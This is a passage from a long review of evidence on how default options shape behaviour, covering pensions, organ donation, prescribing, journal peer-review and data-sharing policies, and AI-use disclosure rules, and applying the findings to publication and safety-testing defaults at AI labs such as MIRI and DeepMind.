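Pension defaults have large effects even on people who have weeks to act. In the company that Madrian and Shea studied, 86 percent of new employees joined the plan when joining was the default, compared with 50 percent when they had to sign up. Read literally, the results from White and colleagues would instead predict little or no default effect on a launch decided in three days or a paper decided over six months, because both give people far more than six seconds.

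The participants with no time limit had nothing to do but answer the question, whereas a researcher with six months to decide whether to publish a paper has plenty of other work and may spend only a few minutes on the decision. The time available is therefore a poor guide to how much attention a decision gets.

When a lab is deciding whether to release a model, people with strong views may argue for days, so a default should have little effect on the answer. Smaller questions, such as whether to repeat a safety test on the final version, may get only a few seconds at the end of a long meeting. These resemble the two-second condition, so the default is likely to prevail. If the fourth experiment is a guide, this risk is greatest when time runs out unexpectedly, for example because a competitor's release brings the launch date forward.

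A paper has the opposite problem, because the author never has to decide at a particular time. The default persists because the author puts off deciding, as in the procrastination model of Carroll and colleagues, so allowing more time would probably strengthen the default. Setting a date for the decision would help more. Both predictions are extrapolations from choices about dimes and pensions, and no experiment appears to have tested them on research teams.

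### Experiments with professionals

Most of these experiments tested members of the public. Uri and colleagues describe one exception, in which economists registering for a conference could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their travel. Thirty-nine percent paid when they had to opt in, compared with 44 percent when paying was the default. That 5-point difference is far below the average of 27. Economists may be unusually hard to steer, but defaults also tend to have smaller effects on everyone's environmental choices.

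Expertise does not reliably protect people from the influence of defaults. Joe and colleagues mention a medical study in which defaults had large effects on how often doctors prescribed generic drugs, a decision well within their competence. This result is compatible with the one for economists if the doctors mostly didn't mind which version the patient got, while the economists had already made up their minds about carbon offsets.

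In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments on whether nudges still work when people are told about them. This question matters for labs because their staff usually know what the default is and who set it. Most of the experiments involved defaults, but they took place online with weak incentives, and only two tested a meaningful nudge in the field. The results don't rule out that disclosure strengthens or weakens the effect.

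### What single choices leave out

Participants in these experiments typically choose once, alone, and never meet the person who set the default. Research teams make similar decisions many times, in front of colleagues and managers whose opinions matter to them. The experiments can't show whether these differences make defaults stronger or weaker, and there are reasons to expect either.

Suppose a team of five is about to accept a default that deserves a challenge, and each member independently has a 20 percent chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 67 percent. But if each member's chance falls to 5 percent because they assume somebody else will object, the team's chance drops to 23 percent. An experiment that tests people alone can estimate the 20 percent, but not how far it falls in a group.

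Repetition can also make a small effect large. Suppose a paper has to pass five reviews, and its chance of passing each one is 95 percent if the default is to continue but 90 percent if the default is to stop. Then 77 percent of papers pass all five under the first default and 59 percent under the second. An experiment could easily miss the 5-point effect at each review, but over five reviews it grows to an 18-point difference in the share of papers published.

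Teams also learn from earlier decisions, which an experiment that ends after one choice can't measure. The first request for an exemption may take a week to write, and the tenth may take ten minutes because the team copies the ninth. Other teams can cite the first approval as a precedent, until everyone expects the exception and a team that follows the written default has to explain why.

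## Field studies that followed defaults through to outcomes

Most experiments on defaults end when the participant chooses. Field researchers have checked years later whether choices made under a default affected outcomes in pensions, organ donation and medical prescribing. In all three areas, a new default quickly changed the recorded choices, but its effect on outcomes ranged from large to undetectable.

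### Pension savings after people change jobs

Madrian and Shea found that automatic enrolment raised pension plan membership by 36 percentage points, but they were less sure that it would raise savings. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), they noted that most members kept the default contribution rate, and that in their simulations automatic enrolment could lower total savings within a few years. For example, an employee who would have chosen to save 6 percent of pay might never get round to raising their contribution from a 3 percent default.

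*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked employees' savings at nine US companies that changed their pension defaults between 2005 and 2011. Some companies began enrolling new employees automatically, some began raising members' contributions every year unless they objected, and some did both. The changes applied only to people who joined after a certain date, so the economists compared 62,430 employees who joined in the following year with 55,937 who had joined in the year before. This was not a randomised trial, but they adjusted for differences in age, sex, pay and length of service.

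Four of the companies introduced automatic enrolment alone. There, the estimated gain depends on how far one follows the money:

| What the estimate counts | Extra saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| First-year contributions, projected forward | 2.0% |
| Contributions over five years, minus employer money that leavers forfeited | 1.5% |
| The same, minus withdrawals | 0.7% |

Adjusting for differences between the groups makes the last figure 0.6 percent of pay, about a fifth of what employees saved without automatic enrolment. The default therefore raised savings, but by much less than the first year suggested. Some of the gain may also have come from borrowing. Choi and colleagues cite research by John Beshears and others that found extra unsecured debt offset about 20 percent of the pension savings created by automatic enrolment.

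Part of the early effect of automatic enrolment disappeared because many employees who had to sign up themselves did so later. In one set of figures from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, membership among these employees rose from about 55 percent after two months to 80 percent after twenty. For the late joiners, automatic enrolment would mainly have changed when they joined.

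The larger loss came when people left their jobs. Depending on the company, between 43 and 90 percent of new employees had left within five years, and on average 42 percent of a leaver's savings came out as cash. A second default contributed to this. The employer could close an account holding less than 1,000 dollars and send the leaver a cheque, unless the leaver asked to move the money to another retirement account. Nearly all the money in such accounts came out as cash. Automatic enrolment created more small accounts, so some of the money it put into the pension system came out again through the second default.

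The default contribution rate also mattered. At one company, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing by 72 percentage points, but the default rate was only 2 percent of pay, and about a fifth of new employees left before it took effect. Another company set the rate at 5 percent, the highest of the four, but had the smallest gain in the unadjusted figures. Its employees would have saved a lot anyway, and the default seems to have kept some of them below the rate they would have chosen, much as Madrian and Shea had feared.

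Annual increases, which had looked even more promising, took effect less often than earlier research suggested. Choi and colleagues counted only increases that took place, and found that across 21 plans, contributions rose for 43 percent of employees on the first date and for 29 percent on the third. Earlier researchers had put acceptance at about 85 percent, but they had mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. At the two companies that added annual increases to existing automatic enrolment, the gain was 0.2 percent of pay.

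That figure is low partly because of the companies in the sample. If acceptance had matched the 60 to 63 percent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, the gain could have been as high as 0.9 percent. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose from 2 to 8 percent of pay without a significant increase in opt-outs, although employees who opted out also gave up a growing employer contribution.

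### Organ donors on the register and in the hospital

An organ donation default changes only a person's legal status until that person dies, possibly decades later, whereas a pension default moves some money every month. An opt-out law can register people as donors without any of them making a decision, so high registration rates are a poor guide to how many people receive organs.

Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, compared donation before and after the switch to opt-out in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds that a person became a donor after death were already rising by about 2.7 percent a year. The switch had no detectable effect on those odds, with a central estimate of a 1.7 percent fall and an interval from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise. Donation also grew no faster after the switch. The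 main weakness is the small sample, since only five of 39 opt-out countries had suitable records of a real change in practice.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and also found no clear average gain. It compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in, counting the nations of the United Kingdom separately. After the switch, there were 1.2 more deceased donors per million people than expected, with an interval from 0.7 fewer to 3.1 more. Results varied widely between countries, with Argentina and Wales each gaining about 5 donors per million and England losing about 3. Argentina and Wales were also in Dallacker and colleagues' sample, so the choice of method clearly affects the results.

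Güntürkün and colleagues also found 4.6 fewer living donors per million, a drop of 29 percent. Living donors mostly give a kidney, often to a relative, and the new laws did not apply to them. In surveys and experiments, people were less willing to become living donors when they believed opt-out had already solved the shortage. If that belief explains the drop, a default can reduce a related activity that nobody meant to change.

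The economist Stefan Felder disputes the finding. According to the University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?*, Felder showed that it depends heavily on Turkey and Cyprus, where living donation fluctuates a lot, and on an assumption that places pandemic years after the switch. Without that assumption, the fall in living donors disappears and the rise in deceased donors becomes statistically significant. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or early 2021, so the law's effect is hard to separate from the pandemic's.

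Comparisons between countries favour opt-out more strongly. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, studied 26 countries over 21 years. Opt-out countries had almost 10 more transplants from deceased donors per million people, after adjustment for health spending and religion. But only the Netherlands changed its law during the period. The opt-out countries were also much more likely to be mostly Catholic, so it is difficult to separate the law's effect from the culture's. Studies of places that changed their default are better evidence for a government or lab considering such a change.

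Families can still refuse donation after a country switches to opt-out consent, which helps explain why a switch can achieve so little. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) covers England and the Netherlands, which both switched in mid-2020. In England, 69 percent of families approached by staff agreed to donation in 2020, but only 57 percent did in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably did not cause the decline in consent, and public opinion of the health service worsened sharply over the same period. Still, families have refused in more than half of recent cases where the law presumed consent.

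The Netherlands combined a default with something close to active choice. It gave every adult the chance to register a decision, and recorded "no objection" for those who did not respond. The number of people on the register doubled from 7 million to 14 million, but many of them used it to refuse. When staff checked the register for potential donors in intensive care, they found a recorded refusal for 16 percent in 2017 and 39 percent in 2025. Consent went from about 34 percent of potential donors before the switch to 36 percent after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of donors rose modestly, partly because more people donated after euthanasia.

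The Dutch figures also show that few cases depend on the default. About 20 in every 100 potential donors are in the "no objection" group, and their families refuse more than half the time. If these families agreed 10 percentage points more often, there would be two more consents per 100 potential donors.

An opt-out default fills the organ donor register because nobody has to act, but that also gives families some reason to doubt presumed consent. Registering under opt-in is evidence of what the person wanted, whereas doing nothing under opt-out may mean support, indifference or never having thought about it. When researchers in Wales interviewed 85 relatives for *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*, only 15 accepted doing nothing as a positive choice to donate.

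Hospital procedures can also stay much the same after a legal default changes. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, found that the English health service had added presumed consent to its existing opt-in system and adapted the old forms. The law was meant to make families support their relative's decision, but in practice they could still override it. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, though here politicians deliberately kept the law weak so that the state would not appear to be taking people's organs.

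Even with consent, a hospital needs trained staff to identify donors, talk to families and organise the surgery. Spain has the world's highest donation rate and adopted opt-out in 1979, but donation did not begin to rise until ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the rise to a new network of transplant coordinators and better training. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, are more hopeful that opt-out can increase transplants, but they also think it needs support for families and enough hospital capacity.

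### Prescriptions that doctors can change

Doctors writing prescriptions resemble AI researchers more than pension savers do. They are experts working in their own field, and they make similar decisions many times, using software that their employer controls. The default also sets the prescription directly. If a form already contains "10 tablets" and the doctor signs it unchanged, the prescription is for 10 tablets, and nobody has to carry out the doctor's intention later or check that the doctor meant it.

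The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried two defaults to get doctors to prescribe generic drugs, which are cheaper than brand-name versions. The first changed the search screen so that internal medicine doctors saw only generics unless they clicked on another tab. This raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points, according to *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). In November 2014, the health system instead added a "dispense as written" checkbox to the prescription screen for all specialties. Patients got the generic equivalent unless the doctor ticked it. Penn Medicine reports that the generic share rose immediately from 75 percent to more than 98 percent. Its *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* reports that the effect had lasted when the health system checked two and a half years later.

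This was a before-and-after comparison, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have caused such a sudden jump. With the first default, doctors still had to pick a generic from a list. The second worked even if a doctor chose the brand name out of habit, so the drugs patients received could change even if doctors thought and typed the same things as before.

Doctors overrode the default when they had a medical reason. Synthroid, a thyroid drug, contains different hormone levels from its generic version, and doctors insisted on the brand 22 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for most drugs. This fits the prediction that experts override a default when they have firm views and otherwise keep it.

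The effect of such a default may last only as long as the default does. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, describes a default meant to get doctors to order a platelet count, a blood test, after a transfusion. The share of patients for whom they ordered one rose from 7 percent to 59.4 percent, then fell to 7.5 percent when the researchers reversed the default. The doctors had apparently not formed a habit or become convinced that the test was useful.

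Preset quantities can have large effects too. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* found that a 90-day default raised the share of statin prescriptions that covered 90 days from 70.7 percent to 91.7 percent. The increase was still 20 percentage points when measured against prescriptions for another drug. Before the change, Hispanic patients were 19.9 points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get a 90-day supply, and the default narrowed that gap to 6.9 points. These figures don't measure whether patients took more of their pills.

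Doctors were much less willing to follow a preset when they prescribed opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. The emergency physician Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues tested the effect of presets at two California hospitals. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) describes how they set the preset quantity to 5, 10 or 15 tablets or left it blank, and changed it every four weeks in random order without telling the doctors. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the preset added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, or 0.08 after adjustment for other factors. At those rates, cutting the preset by 10 tablets would remove only one or two from a prescription, which averaged about 15 before the study.

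*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger trial in New York that followed patients for a further 30 days. The researchers randomly divided 36 clinics and emergency departments in one health system, covering 21,331 patients, into two groups. One group got a preset of 10 tablets, while the other kept the old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. Compared with the old settings, the new preset raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets.

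The study needed a comparison group because doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids anyway. In that group, the average prescription fell from 45 to 35 tablets with no change in the default. At the sites with the new preset, it fell from 32 to 25. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the whole seven-tablet drop to the default, more than three times its estimated effect. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* has the same problem. It found that prescriptions after surgery were 35 percent smaller over the five years after a health system lowered its preset, but opioid prescribing was falling across Connecticut at the time.

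In the New York trial, patients under the new preset still had 2.7 fewer tablets in total over the next 30 days, with no significant rise in repeat prescriptions, clinic visits or hospital stays. However, the fall in the total opioid dose over those 30 days was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the smaller preset led to more repeat prescriptions and emergency visits among patients on the more tightly regulated opioids than among the other patients. Bachhuber and colleagues did not measure addiction or overdose, so the trial showed that prescribing changed but not that patients were better off.

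### Defaults that act and defaults that record an intention

The generic-drug default puts the choice into effect directly, whereas an organ donation default records an intention that other people have to carry out. Default pension enrolment makes a contribution every month, but the saver can later withdraw the money. Choi and colleagues suggest that making retirement savings harder to withdraw would preserve more of the gain from enrolment.

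AI labs could use either kind of default for publication. Software could post each finished paper on a set date unless someone stopped it. A project form could instead have "publish" already selected, but that would only record an intention. The author would still have to write the paper, a manager would have to allow time for it, and a reviewer might have to approve it. If organ donation is a good guide, preselecting "publish" could change almost every project record but have little effect on what gets published.

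Preselecting "publish" could even reduce the number of papers published. Suppose authors normally ask to publish 40 papers a year, and two people must approve each one. Both approvers know that the author cared enough to ask, and each approves 90 percent of the papers they see, so 32 are published. After the lab preselects "publish", 80 papers arrive with that mark. The mark no longer shows that the author cares, so each approver now approves only 60 percent of the papers they see, and 29 are published.

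A shortage elsewhere in the process can cancel a default's effect on outcomes. If both approvers would accept every paper but only have time to read 25 a year, the lab will publish 25 whether authors submit 40 or 80. The lab would publish more by giving the approvers more time than by changing the form, much as Spain seems to have gained more from transplant coordinators than from its presumed-consent law.

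The platelet default got doctors to order far more blood tests, but we can't tell from the number of orders whether anyone read the results or treated a patient differently. Likewise, if a lab tested every new model automatically, we couldn't tell from the number of tests whether anyone read the results or acted on them.

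## Defaults and requirements set for researchers by journals, conferences and universities

Journals, conferences and universities also set rules for researchers, and outsiders have checked how many follow them. Of the measured evidence, this comes closest to the situation in an AI lab because it concerns experts making decisions about their own work. Compliance ranges from nearly everyone to about one paper in a thousand. It is highest where the journal or university carries out the default itself, and lowest where authors must do something that nobody checks.

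### Publishing the peer reviews

Before a journal accepts a paper, it asks other experts, called referees, to review it. Traditionally only the authors and editors saw the reviews. Some journals now publish them alongside the paper, but their rules for doing so differ.

The EMBO Journal, which covers molecular biology, began publishing peer reviews in 2009, and its sister journals followed a year later. Authors and referees can opt out. EMBO's *A decade of transparent peer review* (2019) gives the share of articles published with their reviews. Methods in Ecology and Evolution asks authors when they submit a paper whether they want to take part or opt out, according to its *Transparent Peer Review Pilot Update* (2021). Nature Communications asks after it accepts the paper, and reported its first results in *Transparent peer review one year on* (2016). The PLOS journals also let authors choose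 after acceptance, and Barnett and Spick's *Who chooses open peer review* (2026) counts the choices for more than 115,000 articles.

| Journal | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EMBO's journals | Reviews published unless someone opts out | Over 95% of articles |
| Methods in Ecology and Evolution | Authors asked at submission, may opt out | 89% of authors stayed in |
| Nature Communications | Authors asked at acceptance | About 60% of papers |
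| PLOS journals | Authors choose at acceptance | 40% of articles |

In EMBO's *Increasing trust in research with transparent peer review* (2022), Bernd Pulverer, EMBO's head of scientific publications, put the opt-out rate below 1 percent for both authors and referees. The gap between the opt-out journals and the others is at least as large as the average gap of 27 percentage points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found in experiments.

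The default can't explain all of the difference between the journals, though. They cover different fields, and authors who dislike published reviews may avoid EMBO altogether. The journals also ask at different stages. Authors asked at submission haven't seen the reviews and may want to please the editor, while authors asked after acceptance know exactly what readers would see. This timing could explain much of the difference between Methods in Ecology and Evolution and Nature Communications, since both ask every author.

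The labels "opt-in" and "opt-out" are also unreliable. Nature Communications (2015) announced that it would publish reviews "unless the authors ask us not to", which describes an opt-out. A year later, the journal wrote that authors were "opting in". In practice, it asked each author at acceptance whether to publish the reviews, which is closer to an active choice.

In 2020, Nature began letting authors opt in to having their papers' reviews published. For papers submitted from 16 June 2025, it publishes the reviews automatically. A footnote in the announcement, *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025), calls this mandatory, so it is a requirement and not a default. An author who objects has to submit to another journal. Nature Communications made the same change for direct submissions in 2022. The announcement gives no figure for how many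 Nature authors had opted in, so it is unclear how many more papers will now come with reviews.

Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied five Elsevier journals before and during a trial in which referees could not opt out of having their reports published. After adjusting for broader trends, they found that publication had no significant overall effect on referees' willingness to review, their recommendations or the time they took. The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6 to 30.9 percent, but willingness was already declining, and it also fell at five comparable journals outside the trial.

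Referees in the trial could also choose to have their names published, and only 8.1 percent did. Bravo and colleagues think the rest probably wanted protection from retaliation. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018) reports that 12 percent of authors at the Nature journals chose the option to hide their names from referees. Neither study tested how many people would have kept the same option if it had been the default.

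Researchers who opt in can also differ from those who don't. Authors from less prestigious institutions were more likely to hide their names, and the journals rejected those papers more often. The papers may have been weaker, or their authors may have missed out on the advantage of a famous name. In the PLOS data, authors who chose to publish their reviews seem to have had stronger papers. Articles with published reviews had a retraction rate about 25 percent lower, after adjustment, and received about 7 percent more citations. Barnett and Spick suggest that authors who are confident in their work are more willing to show the reviews.

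When a lab holds safety reviews only at a team's request, asking for one may suggest to colleagues that the team is worried. Reviewing every team avoids this, because being reviewed then reveals nothing about a particular team.

Time alone doesn't make an opt-in practice the norm. Ewe (2026) notes in *Opening up peer review* that the opt-in rate at PLOS rose after the policy began but has levelled off in recent years. Barnett and Spick propose making it possible to opt in with a few clicks.

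### Permission to share a paper, and the paper itself

Harvard's open-access policy gives the university a licence to share its academics' articles unless the author gets a waiver. Nobody knew at first whether authors would request waivers for most of their articles, but after 13 years the waiver rate was below 5 percent, according to *Author rights and the Harvard open access policies* (Suber, 2021). Peter Suber ran the Harvard office that carries out the policy and was defending it against a critic, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California have reported similarly low rates. Getting a waiver at Harvard takes 30 seconds on a web form, so effort can't explain the low rate there.

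Authors may have little reason to want a waiver. Suber explains in *Harvard-style rights-retention open-access policies* that they generally get one only when their publisher demands it, and that fewer than five publishers do so systematically. The waiver rate therefore mostly measures how often publishers demand waivers. If the largest publishers all began to demand them, the rate could rise steeply even if no author changed their mind about open access.

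Harvard also expects authors to deposit a copy of each article, but it doesn't penalise those who don't. Suber treats permission and collection as separate problems, and thinks the licence doesn't affect how hard it is to collect articles.

MIT was free to share most of the articles its faculty had published since its open-access policy passed in 2009, but its open-access collection held fewer than half of them. The collection's share was 44 percent by June 2016, up from 43 percent a year earlier (Price, 2016), and the next figure from MIT Libraries was 46 percent. Authors obtained waivers for fewer than 5 percent of articles, so at least 49 percent were free for MIT to share but missing from the collection. At the University of California, only 25 percent of faculty were depositing articles in July 2016, according to a headline on the same site as Price's report.

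Few academics at these universities sought waivers, and most probably had no objection to open access. But the waiver rate doesn't measure how many papers became openly available, because someone still had to find the right version of each manuscript and upload it.

Researchers tend to deposit more of their papers under stricter open-access policies. PASTEUR4OA, a project that compared these policies around the world, found that the average deposit rate was more than four times as high at institutions with mandatory policies as at those without, according to infoDOCKET (2015). Deposit was also more common where authors could not waive it and where the institution linked it to research evaluation. An institution can make that link by, for example, counting only deposited papers when it assesses staff.

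Institutions also received more deposits when their policies let authors waive open access. A policy can thus require authors to deposit a paper while letting them choose whether to make it open access. These are only correlations, and institutions that care most about open access may write stricter policies and put more work into collecting papers. Still, the combination would suit a lab, which could require a write-up of every finished project and decide separately whether to publish it.

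### Promises to share data

Many journals require a data availability statement, in which authors explain whether and how other researchers can get the data behind a paper. Authors commonly offer the data "upon request". The journal can easily check that the statement is there, but authors share the data after publication, if at all.

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested researchers' promises to share data by asking for it. From all the articles published in January 2019 by 333 journals that require a data sharing statement, they selected the 1,792 whose authors had written that they would share. Only 254 authors replied, according to the results quoted in metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, and 123, or about 7 percent of the 1,792, provided the data.

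Most requests failed because authors didn't reply, rather than because they refused. Nearly half of those who replied sent the data, but 1,538 never answered. When an author ignores such an e-mail, the data stay private by default, whatever the statement in the paper promises. Some authors may have changed jobs or missed the message, so these figures don't prove that 93 percent had been insincere, but researchers who need the data still can't get them.

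A new rule requiring data-sharing statements can fail to produce them. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before a policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors with 65 from after it. None of the earlier trials had a data-sharing statement, compared with 11 of the later ones. Five of those 11 offered data on request, but when the researchers followed the stated procedure, they could not reach anyone. Data were available for two trials in each group, so this small sample shows no increase in sharing after the policy.

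Larger samples show a similar pattern. metaresearch.nl cites a study in which almost 70 percent of clinical trial reports declared that data would be shared, but fewer than 1 percent had made data openly available. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* describes an analysis of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020, in which 9 percent stated that all their data would be made public and 3 percent did so. The article also cites a PLOS Medicine paper that attributes the problem to weak enforcement and describes monitoring at most journals as "almost non-existent".

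A legal requirement doesn't guarantee that trial results get reported. A 2007 US law requires the results of registered clinical trials to be reported in a federal database. Many of the companies and universities that run trials still ignore it, and officials have done little to enforce it, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*.

A journal can ask for data before publication instead of relying on authors' promises to share it. Pulverer describes such a rule at EMBO's journals, which now require authors to post the source data behind their figures. Editors can then examine the data for signs of error or misconduct. EMBO has not reported how many authors comply, but its editors can check while they are still able to delay the paper.

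### Disclosing the use of AI

Since 2023, many journals have told authors to disclose any use of AI in writing a paper. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. The other 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

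He and Bu estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. The amount grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy, and three other detection methods supported this result.

This result is a poor test of disclosure rules, although the study's title describes it as a failure. Almost all the policies allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so an author could comply fully and still use as much AI as before, provided they disclosed it. The result shows that the policies did not noticeably discourage AI use, which few of them were meant to do.

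In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI use, or about 0.1 percent. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Even then, they estimate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

About 70 percent of all the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with one. If the papers in the sample were spread roughly evenly across the journals, policies with no effect would have produced much the same split, so the split alone is not good evidence that the policies worked.

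The count of 76 is probably too low. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for them just before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission system. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers may predate the rule. Neither problem seems large enough to change the conclusion, since ten times as many disclosures would still be only 1 percent of papers.

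He and Bu suggest several reasons why authors don't disclose their use of AI. Authors may not know the rule, or may be unsure whether it covers using AI to correct their grammar. They may also fear that editors and referees will think less of the work. The right remedy depends on which reason matters most. A clearer rule would help confused authors but would do little for those who expect disclosure to harm their reputation.

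Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, propose a way to make disclosing AI use easier. The five largest publishers, which together have more than 10,000 journals, all now require disclosure, but authors use many different formats. Under the proposal, the AI agent that helped with the research drafts a standard checklist from its conversations with the researcher, who then corrects and approves it. This could make disclosures much more detailed, but it is still opt-in because the researcher has to ask the agent for the checklist. A basic disclosure already takes only a sentence or two, which suggests that effort isn't what stops most authors from disclosing.

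A busy author may approve an automatic draft without reading it, much as some doctors sign a prescription without changing the preset number of tablets.

### Forms at a machine-learning conference

Many researchers at AI labs publish at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, whose rules for authors have varied in strictness. In 2019, it began encouraging authors to submit their code but did not require it for acceptance. In 2020, it required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work on society. In 2021, it replaced that requirement with a checklist covering ethics and reproducibility.

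The organisers now reject papers submitted without the checklist. But authors may answer "no" to a question, such as whether they have released their code, and a "no" is not generally a reason for rejection. The rule therefore requires authors to complete the checklist, but not to follow the practices on it. It may still lead some authors to release their code, because they would otherwise have to admit to withholding it. The number of completed checklists doesn't measure how often this happens.

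### Why some rules change practice

The most reliable defaults in these cases, EMBO's published reviews and Harvard's licence, took effect without further action from the researcher, as with generic prescriptions. Where authors still had to find a manuscript, prepare data or write a disclosure, doing nothing led to the opposite of the intended result.

When authors do have to act, it matters whether their paper can be published before they do. A journal has the most influence over authors just before it publishes their paper. A promise to share data comes due after publication, when the journal has little left to withhold. Linking deposits to research evaluation gives the university another chance to secure them, because academics want to be evaluated well.

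A rule is also easier to ignore when breaches are hard to detect. MIT can count the articles missing from its collection, but only the person who asks for data learns that an author didn't reply. Undisclosed AI use is even harder to detect. He and Bu's method estimates the amount of AI text in a large group of papers and can't show whether a particular author used AI, so an editor who wanted to enforce a disclosure rule would have little proof.

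Making breaches visible is not enough if nobody acts on them. MIT's percentage barely changed from year to year although the library tracked it, and researchers lost nothing by failing to comply. Sponsors of clinical trials also leave gaps in a federal database with little consequence.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that some tasks are harder than others. Letting a journal publish a review takes no work, while preparing a dataset for strangers to use can take days. No study here varied the checks while keeping the task the same, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes. But difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, because disclosing AI use takes about a minute and had the lowest compliance.

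### How AI lab staff differ from academics

Academics can often avoid a rule by going elsewhere. For example, an author who doesn't want the peer reviews of their paper published can choose a journal other than Nature. A researcher at an AI lab usually can't take a finding to a competitor with a more open policy, because their employer owns the work. A lab's default is therefore probably harder to avoid than a journal's, whether it favours publication or secrecy.

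A lab can also see much more of its researchers' work than a journal, which receives a finished paper. The lab has records of its staff's experiments, computing use and documents, so it could check automatically whether somebody ran a required test and withhold computing time until they had. Compliance with journals' rules is low partly because journals can observe so little, and a lab that wanted its rule followed could achieve higher compliance. It may not want to, particularly if the rule exists mainly to satisfy outsiders.

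Academics usually need publications to get a job or a promotion. Lab staff may depend on them much less, because their employer can reward unpublished work. If so, a default should affect lab staff's papers more than academics' papers, although nobody appears to have measured this.

Trade secrets make failures harder to discover, so a lab could have a record as poor as that of the data-sharing statements without outsiders noticing. Gabelica and colleagues could expose broken promises because the papers were public and anyone could write to the authors. MIT could calculate what was missing from its collection because it could count its faculty's published articles. Outsiders can't do the same for findings that a lab never announces, and they can't request a report on a test they don't know took place.

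Approvers at AI labs also have different interests from those at Harvard. Harvard loses little by granting a waiver, but a lab may profit from keeping a method secret or publicising a flattering result. If publication were the default, the lab might publish minor papers and make exceptions for valuable ones. Its exception rate could then be as low as Harvard's even if it withheld most of its important findings.

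Harvard's waivers mostly reflect what publishers want, and a lab's exceptions could similarly reflect what its product or legal teams want. To interpret the number of exceptions it grants, a lab would need to record who asked for each one and why.

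## Publication defaults at AI labs

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, stopped publishing most of its research by default. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. MIRI explained its decision at length, while most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's comes from scientists who spoke anonymously to a newspaper. Both organisations do AI research, so these cases are more directly relevant than the evidence on pensions or journals, but neither had a comparison group.

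A closed default can keep a finished paper inside the lab, delay it, or lead researchers who expect a refusal not to start a project. Projects that nobody starts are the hardest to detect, because they leave no paper or rejected request.

### MIRI's closed default

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced the policy in a blog post that other staff helped to write. Under the policy, most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release results only when it expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly.

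MIRI worried that research meant to make AI safer might also help people make it more powerful. Soares compared this risk to probability theory, which was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a picture, though it can't do this by itself. He thought very long publication delays could be justified because it may take years to find out where an idea leads. MIRI also considered its early ideas too confused to be much use to outsiders, and writing them up took time.

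The policy was also meant to change how researchers think. Many at MIRI had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether ideas there would be safe to share. MIRI had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that ideas would stay private, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The new default let them develop an idea before judging whether to publish it.

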